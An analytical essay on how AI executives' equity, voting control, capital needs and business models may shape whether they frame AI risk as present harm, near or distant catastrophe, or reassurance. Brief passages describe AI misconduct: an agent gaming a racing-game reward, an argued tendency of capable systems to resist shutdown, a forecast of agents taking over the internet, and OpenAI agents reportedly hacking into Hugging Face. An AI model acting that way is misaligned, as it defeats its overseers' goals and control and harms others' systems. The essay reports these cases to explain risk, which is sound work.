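# How AI executives' incentives shape whether they present AI risk as near-term or long-term

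## Kinds of AI risk and what company leaders have said about them

Leaders of artificial intelligence (AI) companies publicly disagree about which of the technology's dangers matter most and how soon they will arrive. Sam Altman heads OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Dario Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded a competitor, Anthropic, which he runs. Demis Hassabis leads Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Elon Musk runs xAI and the carmaker Tesla. All four are building AI and have warned that it could go catastrophically wrong. Other executives have told the public not to worry. All of these executives have money, power and reputation at stake in what lawmakers, investors and customers believe about AI, so their audience has reason to ask what motivates their statements. An executive with a large stake may still be right about the risks.

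### Present harms and catastrophic risk

Present harms are those AI systems already cause, such as bias, fraud, surveillance, copyright infringement and harm to users. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) mentions a typical example, automated decisions that treat some people unfairly when they look for a job or apply for credit.

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. "Existential risk" refers to the extreme end of that range. The usual example is loss of control, and the argument for it extrapolates from small failures to systems that do not exist yet. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) describes one such failure, in which developers rewarded an AI agent for collecting points in a computer racing game because they took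 points as a measure of winning. The agent learned to go in circles collecting points without finishing the race. This bug is harmless in a game, but a far more capable system with a badly chosen goal would be harder to correct. It would tend to gather resources and resist being switched off, because more resources would help it pursue almost any goal and being switched off would stop it from pursuing its goal at all. Nobody has seen this happen on a catastrophic scale.

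People could also cause a catastrophe by misusing a powerful AI system. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and crippled infrastructure among the things a malicious user might attempt.

### Two questions inside "near-term" and "long-term"

Writers on AI often call present harms "near-term" and catastrophe "long-term", which conflates how soon a harm would come with how severe it would be.

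In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) identify four distinctions that the two labels combine: whether a researcher focuses on today's systems or much more advanced ones, on immediate effects or distant ones, on well-understood problems or speculative ones, and on harms of every size or only very large ones. They illustrate the resulting confusion with a dispute between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni. Bostrom had argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. Etzioni answered this claim about severity with evidence about timing, citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. Two other researchers, Dafoe and Russell, then pointed out that Bostrom's argument had never depended on an early date.

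The labels also misstate the timing of the harms. Bristow and colleagues observe that "near-term" is wrong for bias and discrimination, which will be around for the foreseeable future, and that "long-term" may be wrong for failures to control AI, which could do significant damage within a decade. They add that the labels favor one side, since "long-term" sounds farsighted and "near-term" sounds myopic.

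For sorting what executives say in public, the two questions are enough. A speaker who dwells on limited harms that are already here uses the present-harm framing. For a speaker who talks of catastrophe, the timing question gives two framings, imminent catastrophe and distant catastrophe. And a speaker can answer the severity question with a no, meaning that nothing terrible is coming on any schedule worth planning for, which is reassurance. (Limited harm that arrives later is also possible, and Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers neglect something close to it: the lasting effects of today's systems on inequality and privacy. It plays little part in the executives' quarrel.)

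Altman framed AI risk as a present harm when he testified before Congress in May 2023. According to CNN, he said using AI to manipulate voters and target disinformation was among "my areas of greatest concern".

Amodei described existential risk as distant at a conference on 10 July 2023, as Oreskovic (2023) reported in the Fortune article *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*. He divided his concerns into short-, medium- and long-term risks. The short-term risks were bias and misinformation. In the medium term, "in a couple years", he expected models to be good enough at science and biology to let people do very bad things they could not otherwise do. The long-term risks would come from models that act by themselves and are hard to stop, with existential risk at the extreme. He advised against panic about the long-term risks, saying, "They're not going to happen tomorrow."

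Amodei presented catastrophic risk as imminent in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote, "Humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power," and doubted that social and political systems were mature enough to wield it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he believed the world would face a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two. He meant machines with the ability of Nobel laureates in many fields, which could produce anything from videos to biological weapons.

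The classic reassurance came earlier, from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, who said he did not worry about advanced AI for "the same reason I don't worry about overpopulation on Mars". Prunkl and Whittlestone quote the line, and according to Brookings, he reportedly said it in 2015. Executives at Nvidia and Meta have since offered their own reassurances.

Amodei's two entries show that one person can frame AI risk differently in different statements. Altman changed his framing in about two weeks, much faster than Amodei did.

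### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement for people in and around the field to sign. The *Statement on AI Risk* says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no date or probability and proposes no particular law. The organisers kept it short to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks.

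More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the statement, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). They included Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, as well as the chief executives of two smaller companies, Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection AI and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, also signed. Much of the list's scientific credibility came from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who share a Turing Award for the research on neural networks behind modern AI.

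Fortune (2023) found that neither Musk nor anyone at Meta had signed the statement, including Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, the third winner of the same Turing Award. The organisers' own *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (Center for AI Safety, 2023) also notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. Insurance Journal's *Top AI CEOs, Experts Raise ‘Risk of Extinction’ From AI* (2023) reports that Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said the Center had asked many Meta employees to sign. He said it had also invited Musk and hoped he would sign within the week.

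Musk's absence is probably weak evidence about his beliefs. In March he had signed another open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months, and in April he told a television interviewer that AI could lead to "civilization destruction". Two co-founders of xAI, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, are on the Center's list. Meta's complete absence is harder to attribute to chance, though the company did not immediately explain it.

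The statement drew suspicion the day it was released. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Gary Marcus, a critic of AI hype who had testified alongside Altman, told CNN that "motives seemed to be mixed". He thought some executives were "genuinely worried about what they have unleashed" and suspected others of raising abstract possibilities to distract from immediate ones. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, argued that talk of "imaginary science fiction scenarios" could let companies get away for longer with taking other people's data and exploiting low-paid workers. She also asked why the executives did not simply stop if they honestly believed they might cause human extinction.

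The charge of distraction fits the sentence better than the press release that accompanied it. There, Hendrycks said that people were already grappling with misinformation and malicious use, and that the world should confront the possible threat from future systems as well. Some signatories had nothing obvious to gain. Fortune's reporter asked the climate campaigner Bill McKibben why he had signed, when warnings of another catastrophe might crowd out his own cause. McKibben answered that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one such problem in time. His signature is not evidence of Altman's motives, but it shows that a person with no company to protect could also sign.

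### What a stated probability of catastrophe means

Researchers call a person's estimate of the chance of disaster from AI their "p(doom)", where p stands for probability. Amodei says he hates the term, but he has given an estimate more than once, most prominently in Axios' *There's a 25% chance that things go really, really badly* (2025). Musk's figures appear in The Spectator's *Elon Musk’s AI predictions should terrify us*, and his latest is in Life.ru's *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин*. The Life.ru item, which is in Russian, is the weakest of these sources because it relays an interview with China Media Group.

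| Date | Speaker | Figure | Outcome | Time limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amodei | "maybe 10% or 20%" | "this will go wrong" | none | Oreskovic |
| October 2024 | Musk | 10 to 20% | "it goes bad" | none | The Spectator |
| 2025 | Musk | 20%, "maybe 10" | robots annihilate humanity | five to ten years | The Spectator |
| September 2025 | Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none | Axios |
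| September 2026 | Musk | 10% | a negative scenario | none | Life.ru |

Amodei's move from 10 or 20% to 25% does not establish that he became more worried, because he may have been estimating the chance of a different event. "This will go wrong", the wording in the outcome column, could cover many outcomes less severe than extinction. He put the other 75% on things going "really, really well", which leaves no room for a middling result. His figures look more like a way of conveying the stakes than the result of a calculation.

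The lack of time limits matters just as much, and only one row of the table gives a limit. A 20% chance spread evenly over ten years is about 2.2% a year, but over a century it is about 0.2% a year.

Even a well-specified figure is a degree of belief, because there are no past AI catastrophes to count in the way an insurer counts house fires. In September 2026, as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Hinton called a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate it. Axios reports that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside hear the number as they would if an aircraft maker's head of safety said it just before take-off.

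An executive's stated probability of catastrophe also doesn't predict what the executive will do. In July 2025, after releasing a new model, Musk said that AI would most likely turn out well, but that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it would not, and would at least like to be alive to see it. However, an executive who has publicly put the chance of catastrophe at 10 or 25% cannot easily dismiss it as fantasy later.

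### How the date became part of the framing

People who worried about superhuman machines have, for most of the idea's history, either expected them in the distant future or given no date. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described how an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years. In 2020 Prunkl and Whittlestone reported that people still used "long-term" for issues arising far in the future from large advances in AI.

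Some leaders now give dates close enough to check. Amodei's forecasts went from "not going to happen tomorrow" in 2023 to a year or two in January 2026. According to an Associated Press report relayed in *They're Building Skynet!! #1879* (Cochrane, 2026), he warned in September 2026 that, without a slowdown, AI could within six to twelve months lead a swarm of agents able to take over the internet. These three forecasts concern slightly different events, so they should not be read as updates to a single prediction, but the timelines are clearly getting shorter. The shift is not confined to company leaders. Bengio, an academic, has said that researchers once expected AI in "decades or centuries" and that it might now be a few years away.

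Much AI policy depends on when people expect superintelligent systems to arrive. In July 2025, Brookings accepted that such systems would be extremely risky to build while their makers cannot reliably specify their goals, but it recommended that policymakers spend most of their time on present harms because it judged the systems remote. Someone who agreed about the severity of the risk but expected the systems in 2027 would recommend the opposite. An executive who predicts when they will arrive is therefore also telling lawmakers how urgently to act and on which problem.

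Company leaders can change their forecasts of when AI risks will arrive without a change in motive. AI systems became much more capable at autonomous work, hacking and AI research in the year to September 2026, and an honest forecaster would have revised their forecast in response.

### Three explanations, and the meaning of a conflict of interest

Three explanations could account for what the executives say:

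- **Strategy:** leaders choose which risks to stress, and how near to place them, for the effect on their audience, whatever they themselves believe.
- **Sincere belief:** leaders hold in private the views that they state in public, and the state of the technology accounts for those views.
- **Sincere belief shaped by interest:** leaders mean what they say, but their stake in the answer has biased how they weigh the evidence, without their knowing it.

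All three start from a conflict of interest, a situation in which a speaker's own gain could bias a judgement that others rely on. The term does not imply that any bias occurred. For example, Brookings published a commentary that judged catastrophe remote, and a note at the end discloses that Meta, which has a stake in that question, gives Brookings money. The note adds that no donation influenced the findings, but the conflict exists even if that is true.

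Critics of the executives often misuse the word "lying." Lying means asserting something one believes to be false. Amodei himself accused the industry of this, telling CBS News in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. Proving the accusation against a particular executive would require evidence that the executive privately thought the danger was greater than he or she admitted. An executive who wrongly believed AI to be safe, and said so, was mistaken but not lying.

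Executives can emphasize one risk over another without saying anything false. Altman spoke to Congress about election disinformation and two weeks later signed a one-sentence statement about extinction risk from AI. He may well have believed in both dangers, in which case he was truthful both times. It is unclear why he stressed one in the hearing and the other in the statement. Perhaps he was just answering the members' questions. If he chose each emphasis for its effect on the audience, he was framing the risks strategically.

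Biased belief, usually called motivated reasoning, is the hardest of these to detect. A person reaches a convenient conclusion by weighing the evidence unevenly, then reports it in good faith. Such an executive would say the same thing in public and in private, so private records, which could expose a liar, would only confirm that the executive meant it.

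## What AI company leaders stand to gain or lose

Outsiders can estimate how much money a leader has at stake, because companies that sell shares to the public must disclose who owns them. Control, jobs and reputation are harder to measure, and some leaders seem to care about them more than money. The stakes differ widely among Amodei, Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang. Huang co-founded Nvidia, which makes the chips behind much of the AI boom, and ran it until he resigned on 12 November 2026 for reasons unrelated to AI risk.

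Salary is a small part of what AI company leaders stand to gain or lose. Zuckerberg takes a salary of $1 a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How Meta struck a deal to keep Mark Zuckerberg in California* (2026). Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, paid him $54,080 in 2025, according to CNA's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*. NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?* puts Altman's reported salary at about $76,000.

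### Equity

Equity is ownership of a company's shares, whose value changes with investors' expectations. Anthropic's ownership became public with its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public. Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 17 November 2026, and trading began two days later.

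Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each. According to Observer, that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including shares that employees and investors have a right to receive later. The shares already issued were worth about $1.1 trillion.

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives the founders' holdings from the prospectus. Amodei had 240,637,980 shares, including some options and stock awards, and sold 3,378,378 of them. At $83 a share, he sold about $280 million worth and kept about $19.7 billion. The other six founders each sold the same number, so the seven together received almost $2 billion and kept more than 98% of their shares.

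Press accounts give different figures for the same holdings. The prospectus puts Amodei's remaining stake at 3.2% of Class A shares alone, the kind the public can buy. His stake is about 1.3% of the fully diluted share count, which is the figure in IBTimes UK's *From OpenAI Rebels to $171 Billion Fortunes*. IBTimes UK also says that each founder planned to sell about $250 million of stock, which is the value of 3,378,378 shares at $74, the middle of the price range Anthropic first proposed.

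A 1.3% stake in a $1.5 trillion company is worth about $19.5 billion, so a 10% change in Anthropic's valuation changes the stake's value by about $2 billion. The founders have pledged to donate 80% of their Anthropic equity to charity. If they do, the same change would move the value of each founder's remaining stake by about $0.4 billion. On the first day of trading, the share price rose from $83 to $97.17, which added about $3.4 billion to each founder's holding, including about $0.7 billion to the 20% each would keep under the pledge.

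The pledge weakens the financial motive but does not remove it. The pledge is not legally binding, as IBTimes UK notes, and $0.4 billion is still a lot of money. A founder who wants to fund a cause also has a reason to want the donated shares to be worth more.

Sam Altman owns no shares in OpenAI directly. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) reports that he has a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment in Y Combinator, which funds startups. His co-founder Greg Brockman, by contrast, had a stake worth nearly $30 billion earlier in 2026, according to NDTV Profit.

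Altman owns stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI. In May 2026, during Musk's lawsuit against him, Musk's lawyer showed the court a list of nine such stakes, worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to CNA's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies*. The largest was a $1.7 billion stake in Helion, a fusion-power company with no revenue, which agreed in 2024 to supply OpenAI with energy in the future. Altman testified that he had recused himself on both sides of that agreement. Still, Helion's value probably depends in part on how much electricity people expect AI to need, so Altman can gain from expectations of rapid AI growth without owning OpenAI shares.

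Musk has by far the most money at stake. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and went public in June. *Elon Musk's SpaceX stake valued at nearly $907 billion after IPO* (Chowdhury, 2026) puts his share of the combined company at 48.4%, though Musk says he has yet to meet the conditions for owning some of it outright. Only part of the value of his stake depends on AI, because SpaceX is mainly a rocket and satellite business. But its board has tied much of his pay to two targets, a permanent colony on Mars and data centers in space with 100 terawatts of computing capacity, according to Zawya's *SpaceX IPO filing lays bare losses and Musk control*. The second target makes sense only if demand for AI keeps growing enormously.

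Zuckerberg is worth about $240 billion, most of it in Meta stock, according to *Meta strikes deal to keep Zuckerberg in California after wealth tax concerns* (Méndez, 2026). Huang owned about 3.61% of Nvidia when he resigned, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom*. The company was worth roughly $4 trillion, so his stake was worth about $144 billion. Nvidia's shares fell more than 12% in early trading on the news, putting the company on course to lose about $500 billion in value. Huang's part of that loss would be about $18 billion, nearly as much as Amodei's entire holding at the offer price.

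### Control of the company

Zuckerberg has shown how much he values control for its own sake. Proposition 40, a California ballot measure, proposed a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' assets, which could have cost him roughly $12 billion. According to the Los Angeles Times, he worried that he would have to sell shares to pay it and so lose votes. CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares* reports that on 1 October 2026 he owned 13.4% of Meta but had 60.6% of the votes, because nearly all his shares carry ten votes each.

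Zuckerberg told Meta's board in September that he planned to put his Palo Alto home up for sale. In October the company agreed to create non-voting shares, some of which he could sell to pay the tax while keeping his majority. In return he promised to stay in California, or wherever Meta has its headquarters, for eight years. A committee of the board also proposed ending his extra votes if he died, left the company or gave up much of his equity, but he indicated he would not support that.

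Anthropic's seven founders are the members of Founder LLC, which owns one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that this power does not depend on the founders' economic stake. They could therefore give away 80% of their equity and keep this voting majority. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that directing the special share takes four of the seven founders, so Amodei cannot do it alone.

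Anthropic's founders share control of the company with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of five trustees who have no financial interest in it and can elect and remove most of the board. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing by the blogger thezvi, concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if employees side with them. The founders also have a reason to stay at the company. If fewer than three remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the special share disappears, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

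When SpaceX filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in May, Musk was due to keep 85.1% of the votes after the offering, according to Zawya.

Altman has no shareholding to protect his job. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI, and its interest was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). Musk's lawsuit asked the court to remove Altman as an officer and director. Power still seems to matter to Altman. Dina reports that when an interviewer asked whether he did the job for power, he said that "would be closer to true" and then described the work as the most interesting and impactful in the world.

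| Leader | Stake | Approximate value | Value of a 10% change | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 1.3% of Anthropic, fully diluted | $19.7 billion at $83 a share | $2 billion, or $0.4 billion if he keeps the pledge | one of seven members directing 50.1% |
| Altman | no direct stake in OpenAI | over $2 billion in companies that deal with it | little, directly | none through direct shares |
| Musk | 48.4% of SpaceX, which owns xAI | $907 billion in August 2026 | $91 billion | 85.1% in the May 2026 filing |
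| Zuckerberg | 13.4% of Meta | $240 billion in total wealth | up to $24 billion | 60.6% |
| Huang | 3.61% of Nvidia when he resigned | $144 billion | $14 billion | no majority |

What these leaders say about AI risk does not line up with the size of their financial stakes. Musk has the most to lose and still gives a 10% chance of a negative scenario. Altman has almost no direct stake in OpenAI's value, yet he signed the same extinction statement as Amodei. Executives at Nvidia and Meta, who have reassured the public, have stakes between Musk's and Altman's.

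A leader's control over their company probably affects how freely they can speak. Musk, Zuckerberg and Anthropic's founders can say something that lowers the share price without shareholders voting them out, while Altman has to keep a board's confidence. Owners with secure control also have a reason to present AI as dangerous enough to need responsible owners, and an equally good reason not to present it as so dangerous that a government should take control of it.

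### Access to capital

Few businesses have ever needed as much outside money as AI companies do. Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Observer. It had also committed to $895.4 billion in future payments, The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* reports, or about twenty years of revenue at that pace. Its public offering and a concurrent private share sale raised about $104.8 billion after fees, less than an eighth of the commitments.

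Meta forecasts that it will need to raise "hundreds of billions of dollars" over several years, according to Méndez. SpaceX's AI division lost $2.47 billion on revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026.

An investor in a company like Anthropic has to believe that AI will become extraordinarily powerful and that nobody will stop the company from selling it. Talk of imminent danger supports the first belief but undermines the second. Anthropic addressed both beliefs in its prospectus. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), the company told investors that AI would change the economy more than industrialization or electricity did, and warned that people could lose control of it. At the opening bell on the first day of trading, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems were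 safe.

An accident can delay fundraising more than a warning does. OpenAI had been on track to sell shares to the public in 2026, but Altman postponed the sale after the company's agents, AI systems that act on their own, hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI software.

The companies also depend on one another. Nvidia and Google each agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's stock in the private sale. Nvidia also sells Anthropic chips, and Google sells it computing capacity. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing over three years, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*. That is $15 billion a year, about 80% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025. If Musk's warnings led to restrictions that slowed Anthropic down, they would hurt a company that both competes with xAI and is one of SpaceX's biggest customers.

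### Lawsuits, regulation and government contracts

Victims of present harms can sue. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Zuckerberg owns 13.4% of the company, so his share of that is up to about $2.4 billion. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a $450 million payment that Anthropic made the same month, the first installment of a copyright settlement.

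An executive who emphasizes present harms may therefore supply evidence to people who are suing or considering it. Warning of a future catastrophe is less legally risky because nobody has suffered it yet. If one did occur, though, victims could quote the warnings to show that the company had foreseen it. Anthropic has told investors that the damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure. The distinction between present harms and future risks is already becoming less clear. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which was both a present harm and a small example of AI acting outside its makers' control.

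Regulation affects the companies differently. A rule requiring expensive testing applies to every developer but may burden small competitors more than large ones. Limits on computing or exports threaten Nvidia directly. Cybernews reports that Huang pushed to keep access to the Chinese market while maintaining close ties with President Trump. A ban on publishing powerful models would hurt companies that release theirs for free. Investors seem to treat regulation mainly as a cost. WGCU reports that technology stocks sank after the November 2026 midterm elections as investors expected the new Congress to crack down on the industry.

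Governments are also customers. The US government accounts for a fifth of SpaceX's revenue, or about $3.7 billion based on 2025 revenue, so Musk has a reason to avoid warnings that antagonize it. Anthropic has already had a dispute with the government. The Pentagon wanted to use its models without restriction, but Amodei refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had previously reserved for foreign adversaries. A federal court ruled in August 2026 that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind.

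A company that sells to the military gains when officials believe AI will soon decide wars. It can lose a sale if it tells them the technology is too dangerous for some of the uses they want.

### Recruitment and standing among peers

AI companies compete for a small number of researchers, and shares are a large part of what they offer. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, plus other awards covering more than 1.1 billion shares. At $83 a share, these holdings were worth nearly $250 billion in total. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees had holdings worth more than $10 million each. If a statement by Amodei lowered the share price, it would make his staff poorer.

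A company's stance on safety can also attract researchers. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they doubted that it would develop AI safely, and some of the people who joined them presumably shared that concern. Those employees would object if Amodei began calling catastrophic risk a fantasy. However, if a leader convinces researchers that catastrophe is close, they may stop building AI.

Leaders have reputations to lose if they change their minds. Amodei has built a company and a public identity on the claim that advanced AI is dangerous, so admitting that he had exaggerated would embarrass him and discredit the reason for founding Anthropic. An executive who has spent years telling people not to worry would look reckless after a serious accident. Both have a reason to keep saying the same thing, whether or not they first said it out of self-interest.

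Altman has found that giving up a financial interest does not necessarily make people trust him. He told Vanity Fair that declining equity was a mistake and called it a "big trust-destroying thing", Dina reports. He explained that most people do not think that way. They understand why someone would work for money, and when someone works without it, they seem to suspect a hidden motive.

### How each framing affects four kinds of business

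The four framings of AI risk suit some businesses better than others. Closed-model companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI charge for access to models they don't release. Anthropic's customers mostly pay by usage, and its five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. A chip seller such as Nvidia earns more whenever anyone builds more computing capacity. Open-model companies publish models that anyone can download and alter. They cannot recall the copies, and they usually make money from services or from cheaper AI in their own products. Advertising companies make money from users' attention and data. Meta has been both an open-model company and an advertising company.

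The entries below are inferences from how each business makes money, not measurements of what the framings have done.

| Framing | Closed models | Chips | Open models | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present harm | **Hurts:** encourages copyright and user lawsuits. **Helps:** a careful company can stand out. | **Hurts:** customers may build less. **Helps:** blame falls on those who use the chips. | **Hurts:** the publisher cannot recall a misused model. **Helps:** draws attention away from catastrophic misuse. | **Hurts:** points to the company's own platforms. **Helps:** little, unless it sells safety tools. |
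| Imminent catastrophe | **Helps:** makes the product sound powerful and supports restricted access. **Hurts:** invites a forced pause. | **Helps:** rival states may rush to buy. **Hurts:** supports export controls and limits on computing. | **Hurts:** gives the strongest case for banning publication. **Helps:** little, unless people fear a few companies controlling AI. | **Helps:** draws attention away from harm to users. **Hurts:** may restrict the AI it builds. |
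| Distant catastrophe | **Helps:** sounds responsible without requiring a pause now. **Hurts:** weakens the case for rules that burden rivals. | **Helps:** gives no reason to limit sales today. **Hurts:** concedes that limits may come. | **Helps:** leaves time to publish. **Hurts:** concedes that later models may be too dangerous. | **Helps:** moves the debate away from current products. **Hurts:** little in the short run. |
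| Reassurance | **Helps:** calms customers and lawmakers. **Hurts:** makes the product sound ordinary and safety work unnecessary. | **Helps:** weakens the case for export controls. **Hurts:** may lower expectations of how powerful AI will be. | **Helps:** removes the main objection to publishing. **Hurts:** damages trust if someone misuses a model. | **Helps:** weakens the case for regulation. **Hurts:** sounds hollow after a large settlement. |

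Open-model companies have a clear reason to avoid describing catastrophe as imminent, and advertising companies have a clear reason to avoid talking about present harms. The incentives of closed-model companies are the hardest to interpret, because warnings and reassurance each bring them large benefits and large drawbacks. Executives can also combine framings, for example by telling investors that AI will soon be enormously powerful and telling lawmakers that the company has the dangers under control.

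The same financial interest can therefore favor opposite statements. Amodei gains about $2 billion on paper when Anthropic's value rises by 10%, but either warning or reassuring the public could help raise that value. Warning helps if it convinces customers and investors that Claude, Anthropic's model, is powerful. Reassurance helps if warnings would bring restrictions or frighten customers away. To predict his statements from his stake, an observer would also need to know which effect he expects to be larger. Musk and Huang both stood to gain from more spending on AI computing, yet Musk has warned of catastrophe for years, while Nvidia's executives have told the public not to worry.

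## The view that warnings of catastrophe serve the companies

Warning about catastrophe could help or hurt a company that sells access to powerful models, but many critics are sure it mostly helps. These critics fall into two groups with opposite politics. One group wants governments to deal with present harms and thinks talk of extinction lets companies escape responsibility for them. The other wants governments to regulate AI lightly and thinks companies use talk of extinction to get rules that keep out competitors.

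The first group expects the warnings to lead to too little regulation of current products, while the second expects too much regulation of future ones. Both could be right if lawmakers wrote strict rules for future models and left current products alone.

### The critics in their own words

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who formerly co-led Google's AI ethics research, made the accusation in June 2023, shortly after the extinction statement. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), she saw talk of an existential threat as a diversion by people who also invest heavily in AI companies. She also questioned the credibility of anyone who switches from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers.

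Emily Bender, quoted by Bristow and colleagues, argues that elites worry about extinction because they are "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first". Speaking to Fast Company in May 2023, Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, similarly objected to treating only future harms as existential when AI was already hurting minorities and workers in insecure jobs.

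The fullest recent version of this view comes from AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on automated decision-making. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, its head of journalism, Kayser-Bril (2026), argues that the industry "floods the zone with potential future risks" to make current ones look small.

The critics of regulation blame the same executives for different reasons. Andrew Ng, who had compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, and so were creating fear of human extinction. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), accused chief executives of seeking "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". David Sacks, another venture capitalist,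 made the accusation against Anthropic in October 2025, while he was advising President Trump on AI. (Andreessen and Sacks have investments of their own at stake.)

The critics describe at least four ways in which a warning could pay off.

### Danger as advertising

A claim that a model could help someone build a biological weapon is also a claim that the model is very good at biology. Customers and investors may conclude that the model is good at other things as well, and some will then pay more for the product or for shares in the company. Bristow and colleagues list two further benefits: dangerous work sounds important, which helps with recruitment, and governments that believe AI will be extremely powerful may race to have the best systems.

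Other dangerous industries have not advertised this way. Kayser-Bril notes that the nuclear energy industry always played down the chance or size of a catastrophe. He takes the contrast as a sign that AI companies have found a new strategy. Another, simpler reason for the difference is that the abilities that would make an AI system dangerous are largely the ones its customers want, whereas the possibility of a meltdown does not make a reactor's electricity more useful.

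The advertising effect is probably strongest when buyers have no better evidence. A company that can test a model on its own work doesn't need an executive's warning to learn what the model can do, but an investor guessing what AI will do in ten years has much less evidence.

### Rules that cost competitors more

Regulatory capture happens when rules, or the officials who enforce them, come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. A firm can achieve this without bribery, and may only need to support a rule that other people want for good reasons.

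In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle described how people with moral and financial motives can support the same law. Baptists in the American South supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and their support gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted the laws kept because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The two groups did not need to deceive each other or even speak.

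Andreessen applied Yandle's terms to AI, using "Baptists" for people who sincerely fear catastrophe and "bootleggers" for chief executives who would profit from the resulting rules. But Yandle's theory does not show that the Baptists are wrong about alcohol. It also provides no way to classify an executive who fears catastrophe but would also profit from regulation, and so fits both groups.

The economic argument for this view comes from Steven Salop and David Scheffman, who pointed out in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs, as long as the measure hurts its rivals more. The measure is profitable if the firm gains more from higher prices or extra customers than it spends.

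Suppose a new law requires every AI developer, whatever its size, to spend $10 million a year on testing, audits and lawyers. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Profit before the law, at 10% of revenue | $1 billion | $5 million |
| Cost of compliance | $10 million | $10 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.1% | 20% |
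| Profit after the law | $990 million | loss of $5 million |

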